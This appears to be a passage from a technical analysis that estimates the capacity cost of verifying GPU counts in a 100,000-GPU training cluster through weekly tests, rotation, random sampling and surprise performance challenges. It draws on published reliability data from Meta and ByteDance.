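The price used here, $2.74 an hour, is what customers of specialised cloud companies were paying for an H100 in mid-October, according to a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53. Newer chips cost more. In September, the trading platform Ornn put the B200 at $6.75 an hour, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Rates have since come under pressure, and some servers have gone unsold, according to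 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. The dollar figures could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the shares of capacity don't depend on the price.

A weekly 35-minute test takes up 0.35% of the week, or about $160,000 of the $46 million that the whole cluster would cost to rent for that time. This is a fair estimate of the test's cost if the cluster runs many small, separate jobs, but it is too low if the cluster trains a single large model.

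### Why a large training job loses more

In synchronous training, the GPUs split the data and the model between them and must combine their results before the next step can begin. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes jobs of this kind at Meta, in which a step takes about 20 seconds. When one node stops, the others soon have to wait for it. If the operator tested all 12,500 nodes one at a time, at 35 minutes each, the job would have to wait 304 days.

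Even one-second challenges can slow training considerably if nodes receive them at different times. If the verifier challenged each node at a random moment in every hour, it would interrupt about 69 nodes during each 20-second training step. If the GPUs waited for one another only at the end of the step, each step would take about a second longer, a loss of roughly 5%. In practice, groups of GPUs exchange data many times within a step, so some of the delays would add up. If the verifier challenged every node in the same second, the loss would be only 0.03%.

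Longer tests force the job to restart, because training software treats a long pause in communication as a failure. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, waits ten minutes by default before reporting one, according to *FFTrainer* (2025), and Meta's newer system waits 60 seconds. A five-minute restart of the whole cluster wastes about 8,300 GPU-hours, or $23,000.

Five minutes is optimistic for a cluster this large. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart takes up to ten minutes at about 100,000 GPUs, even after a lot of work to shorten it. Finding replacement nodes can take five minutes unless the operator keeps some on standby. Setting up the network connections takes about 200 seconds for 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes because the software has to compile programs and load data.

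A job can restart much faster if it keeps the same machines. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut the time to resume a job after a code change from 768 seconds to 65 on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs by leaving the software environment in place instead of rebuilding it. A check that returns every node to its old position could presumably use the same method, though nobody has reported how long this takes on 100,000 GPUs.

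### How often training already stops

Large training jobs restart often even when no verifier interrupts them. According to Lockwood, Meta's Llama 3 training job, which ran on about 16,000 GPUs, stopped 466 times over 54 days in 2024. Only 47 of those stops were planned. The unplanned stops amount to 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day.

Meta's hardware has since become more reliable. In a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Routine host maintenance caused 6.2% of them, so Meta has already seen the effect of taking a server out of a synchronous job.

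Salpekar and colleagues give an average of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. This doesn't fit easily with their own data, since 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day would mean one every 50 minutes in a cluster of 12,500 nodes. But *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026), from another group at Meta, models a cluster of 73,728 newer GPUs with failure rates that imply one failure every 23 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The true interval probably depends on the age and type of the hardware, so a range of 18 to 50 minutes is safer to use.

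With a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery, the job makes progress only 44% of the time. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) also warn that restarts can take up most of the training time in clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this loss by dividing the cluster into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. Each replica trains a complete copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, its replica takes ten minutes to recover, but the others stop for only three. The job therefore runs at full speed for 8 minutes out of 18 and at eleven-twelfths speed for another 7, which brings the effective training time to 80%.

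### Checkpoints, memory and power

Before a planned stop, the operator can save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training state from which the job can continue. Wan and colleagues found that a standard method of saving one held up training for up to 13 seconds, while their own method held it up for a few hundredths of a second. Saving is therefore a small part of the training time lost to a check, provided the operator has time to do it.

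A test that fills the HBM also needs memory that the job is using. Nvidia warns that longer diagnostics can reset the GPU's state, which would kill any job left in its memory. For a short memory test, the operator could copy the job's data to the server's ordinary memory and back. Salpekar and colleagues report that copying one gigabyte between GPU and server memory takes about 60 milliseconds. Copying 80 gigabytes out and back would then take about 10 seconds, if all eight GPUs in a node could copy at that speed at once. The node would need 640 gigabytes of free server memory, and ByteDance's servers have 2 terabytes in total. Copying every hour would use 0.27% of capacity, ten times as much as an hourly one-second challenge.

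Stopping all the GPUs at once also disturbs the power supply. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw up to 70 megawatts, and much of that load disappears within moments when the job pauses. Meta uses a "power smoother" to prevent such abrupt changes. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, a stall triggered the smoother, which added 45 seconds to the recovery. If an hourly one-second challenge triggered it each time, the share of capacity lost would rise from 0.03% to 1.3%. Salpekar and colleagues say they have since found a way to avoid the delay. A challenge made of matrix multiplications would also help, because it draws about as much power as training does, but the gaps before and after it would still be a risk.

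### Three ways to schedule the tests

**A simultaneous pause** stops the job once a week and tests every node for 35 minutes. With a five-minute restart, it takes 67,000 GPU-hours, or 0.40% of capacity. The whole cluster has to wait for the slowest node, so a test that hangs on one machine holds up the rest of the 100,000 GPUs until somebody removes that machine.

**Rotation through spares** keeps the job running while a few nodes at a time leave for testing. To test all 12,500 nodes in a week, the operator needs only about 43 out of service at any moment, but would have to swap a batch every 35 minutes. A synchronous job has to restart whenever its set of nodes changes, so there would be 288 restarts a week. At five minutes each, they would stop the cluster for 24 hours a week.

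Larger batches need fewer restarts but more spares. If the operator divides the nodes into *k* batches a week and each restart takes *r* hours, the lost share of capacity is roughly

1/*k* + *kr*/168,

where the first term is the idle spares and the second is the restarts. The total is smallest when *k* = √(168/*r*). For a five-minute restart, that means about 45 batches of 278 nodes and a loss of 4.5%. Meta faces the same choice when it maintains its servers. Meta (2024) describes working with its AI teams to find the best share of capacity to take down at once, given the cost of idle machines and the cost of interruptions.

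**Using existing interruptions** avoids the extra restarts. Whenever a failure stops the job, the operator swaps some untested nodes for tested ones. With a failure every 18 minutes, swapping about 22 nodes at each restart would cover the cluster in a week. Each tested node has to wait for the next failure before it can return, so it is out of service for about 53 minutes on average, or 85 minutes if failures come every 50 minutes.

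| Weekly 35-minute test of every node | GPU-hours per week | Share of capacity | Tests all GPUs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous pause | 67,000 | 0.40% | yes |
| Rotation, 43 nodes at a time | 2.46 million | 14.6% | no |
| Rotation, 278 nodes at a time | 750,000 | 4.5% | no |
| Existing interruptions | 88,000 to 142,000 | 0.5% to 0.8% | no |

Spares that the operator already owns would make the last two methods cheaper. In one configuration that Quirk and colleagues studied, 8.6% of the GPUs are spares, because a failed machine takes a day to repair. That share of the example cluster would be more than 1,000 nodes. Some would be under repair at any time, but the operator could test the others without taking anything from the training job.

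Meta's replicas would also reduce the capacity lost to rotation, since the operator could remove one replica at a time, test its 1,024 nodes together and let it rejoin. If each removal stalled the other replicas for three minutes, twelve removals a week would take up about 0.8% of capacity. Because of those stalls, this is still twice as much as pausing everything at once.

Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance stops a training job immediately for urgent code changes but holds other changes until a failure interrupts the job. If no failure occurs within a set period, such as 24 hours, the system stops the job anyway. A verifier could schedule checks by the same rule, which would limit how long an operator with unusually reliable hardware could go without one.

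### Meta's tests on working servers

Operators have their own reasons to test machines in service. *Silent data corruption* is a fault in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error, and Meta (2025) says it affects about one device in a thousand. Some chips develop it only after months of use. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives an example in which a few days of testing before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, while tests on deployed machines found 29%.

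Meta's engineers described two ways to run such tests in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). An opportunistic test uses machines that are already out of production, so it takes up little production time but reaches each machine at irregular intervals. A periodic test, run for example every 15 days, takes up more because it pulls the machine out of production. Meta (2022) compared two tools, Fleetscanner and Ripple, after more than three years of use. Fleetscanner runs during maintenance such as firmware upgrades and repairs, and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.

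A verifier could add a 35-minute test to Fleetscanner's schedule using about 0.05% of the cluster's capacity. But a chip removed from the building just after its test could be gone for a month and a half before anyone noticed.

Ripple is more attractive because the server keeps working during the tests. It can share a machine with other programs because it checks whether answers are correct, and slowing the tests down doesn't change that. A performance challenge needs the whole chip to itself, so Ripple is a precedent for very short challenges in pauses between training steps, but not for challenges that run alongside the training job.

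The tests can also cause problems. At ByteDance, Nvidia's EUD diagnostics once removed a limit that engineers had placed on the GPUs' clock frequency, which slowed both the GPUs and the training job. In attestation, a side effect like that could make honest hardware fail the next challenge. Changing the test across a fleet takes time too. *PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's targets as 45 days for a new operating system and 90 for new firmware, so a challenge that relied on new firmware might take three months to reach every server.

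One slow node slows the whole job, so the operator recovers some of the time spent on checks when they catch slow nodes. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that tests nodes offline and monitors them during training. In a training run on thousands of GPUs, the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10, and the variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%. These gains came from testing and monitoring together, on a cluster that evidently already had serious problems. A well-run cluster would gain much less, but a weekly pause that takes 0.40% of the cluster's time would make up for itself if it kept the job about 0.4% faster.

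### Testing a random sample

A verifier can save most of the GPU-hours by testing a few nodes that it picks at random. Call a node fake if it doesn't contain the accelerators that the operator claims. If a share *f* of the nodes are fake and every fake fails the test, a sample of *n* nodes includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of nodes are fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Testing 300 nodes for 35 minutes takes 1,400 GPU-hours, which cost about $3,800. The sample has to grow quickly for the verifier to detect smaller numbers of fakes.

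| Fake nodes among 12,500 | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 125 (1%) | 300 | 1,400 |
| 12 (0.1%) | 2,760 | 12,900 |
| 1 | 11,875 | 55,400 |

Sampling therefore detects large diversions well but small ones poorly. A regulator may well care about diversions of fewer than 1,000 GPUs, which is one per cent of this cluster.

The verifier can spread the sample over time if the fakes stay in place. Testing 100 nodes a week gives a 63% chance of finding at least one fake in the first week and a 95% chance within three. But if a fake passes half the time, the verifier needs about 600 tests instead of 300 to reach the same 95% chance.

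Honest failures also matter more than the formula suggests. In SuperBench's first tests of new hardware, 0.23% of nodes failed the matrix test. At that rate, half of 300-node samples from an honest cluster would contain at least one failure. A fleet that has passed burn-in should fail less often.

An operator with 300 tested spares could swap them for the sampled nodes by restarting the training job once. The restart would take 8,300 GPU-hours, six times as many as the test. Without the spares, the whole cluster would have to wait 35 minutes.

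### Why every GPU has to answer at once

The formula assumes that each node runs its own checks. If an operator has extracted the device keys, one real accelerator might respond using several nodes' keys, as long as the checks don't overlap in time. The verifier could then test 300 nodes or all 12,500 one after another without detecting the fakes.

Testing the 300 sampled nodes at the same moment proves only that the operator has at least 300 working nodes. An operator with 12,375 real nodes could easily use some of them to answer for the fakes in the sample. To reveal a 1% shortage, the verifier has to challenge more than 99% of the identities at once.

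Sampling is therefore reliable only when something ties each answer to its chip, such as an uncompromised key or a hardware fingerprint. This low-overhead method stops working when the verifier can't trust the keys, which is the situation performance challenges are meant for.

The verifier has to send the challenges close enough together that one accelerator can't answer two of them in time. If the fastest chip needs a time *T* to answer and the verifier allows a time *L*, the challenges must start less than 2*T* − *L* apart. For the 2.3-second chain with a 3-second limit, the verifier has 1.6 seconds to send all 100,000 nonces. For a one-minute chain with a 61.5-second limit, it has 58.5 seconds, which is much easier to coordinate, especially across a cluster that spans several buildings, like Meta's.

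A one-minute challenge to all 100,000 GPUs takes 1,700 GPU-hours, only slightly more than the 35-minute test of 300 nodes. So if the verifier has to choose, testing every GPU briefly is a better use of the hardware than testing a sample for longer.

### What surprise adds

An operator who knows when a check will happen can save a checkpoint just before it. A surprise check that erases GPU memory makes the job lose all work since the last regular checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues save to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a stop at a random moment would lose 17 minutes of work on average, or 28,000 GPU-hours across the cluster. With the 250-second interval that Quirk and colleagues assume, the average loss is about 3,500 GPU-hours. ByteDance's system can save after every step, so a job using it would lose almost nothing.

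The verifier could also give a short warning. Finishing a 20-second step and saving a checkpoint by the slower method that Wan and colleagues tested takes about 33 seconds, so a minute's notice would be enough for many systems. It would also give a dishonest operator much less time to prepare than the several minutes usually needed to drain a node.

The table adds up the parts of one surprise check on the whole cluster.

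| Part of the check | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 1 minute | 1,700 |
| Moving the job out of GPU memory and back | 10 seconds | 270 |
| Power smoother, if the pause triggers it | 45 seconds | 1,250 |
| Restart, if the job can't survive the pause | 5 to 10 minutes | 8,300 to 16,700 |
| Repeating lost work, if there was no time to save | 2 to 17 minutes | 3,500 to 28,000 |

In the best case, the job survives the pause and the check takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $5,400. In the worst case, it takes about 47,000 GPU-hours, or $130,000. Even if the worst case happened every week, it would use less than 0.3% of capacity. The best case would require the operator to change its training software so that the job can wait for more than a minute without treating the pause as a failure.

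Random timing doesn't raise the average number of checks. If the verifier checks at random times, once a week on average, chips missing for one week have a 63% chance of being caught, and chips missing for three weeks have a 95% chance.

The verifier could run surprise challenges during restarts that would happen anyway. After each failure in a synchronous job, all the GPUs reload their data, so a challenge at that point needs no extra restart and loses no extra work. The operator would report every restart, and the verifier would secretly pick about one a day for a one-minute challenge. This would take up at most 12,000 GPU-hours a week, or 0.07% of capacity, and less if the challenge could run while the network connections were being set up. But the operator would know that checks come only at restarts, so the verifier would need some at other times too. Meta's replicas would also reduce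 the opportunities, because with them a failure no longer stops the whole cluster.

An operator with several sites is harder to check because it could forward work between them during a challenge, so the verifier would have to challenge all the sites at once. In 2024, Meta was planning for 600,000 GPUs. A one-minute challenge to that many takes only 10,000 GPU-hours, but it would interrupt every training job and service that uses them at the same time. Meta avoids such interruptions during maintenance by using "maintenance trains", which take a small group of servers out of production at a time and guarantee that all the others keep running day and night.
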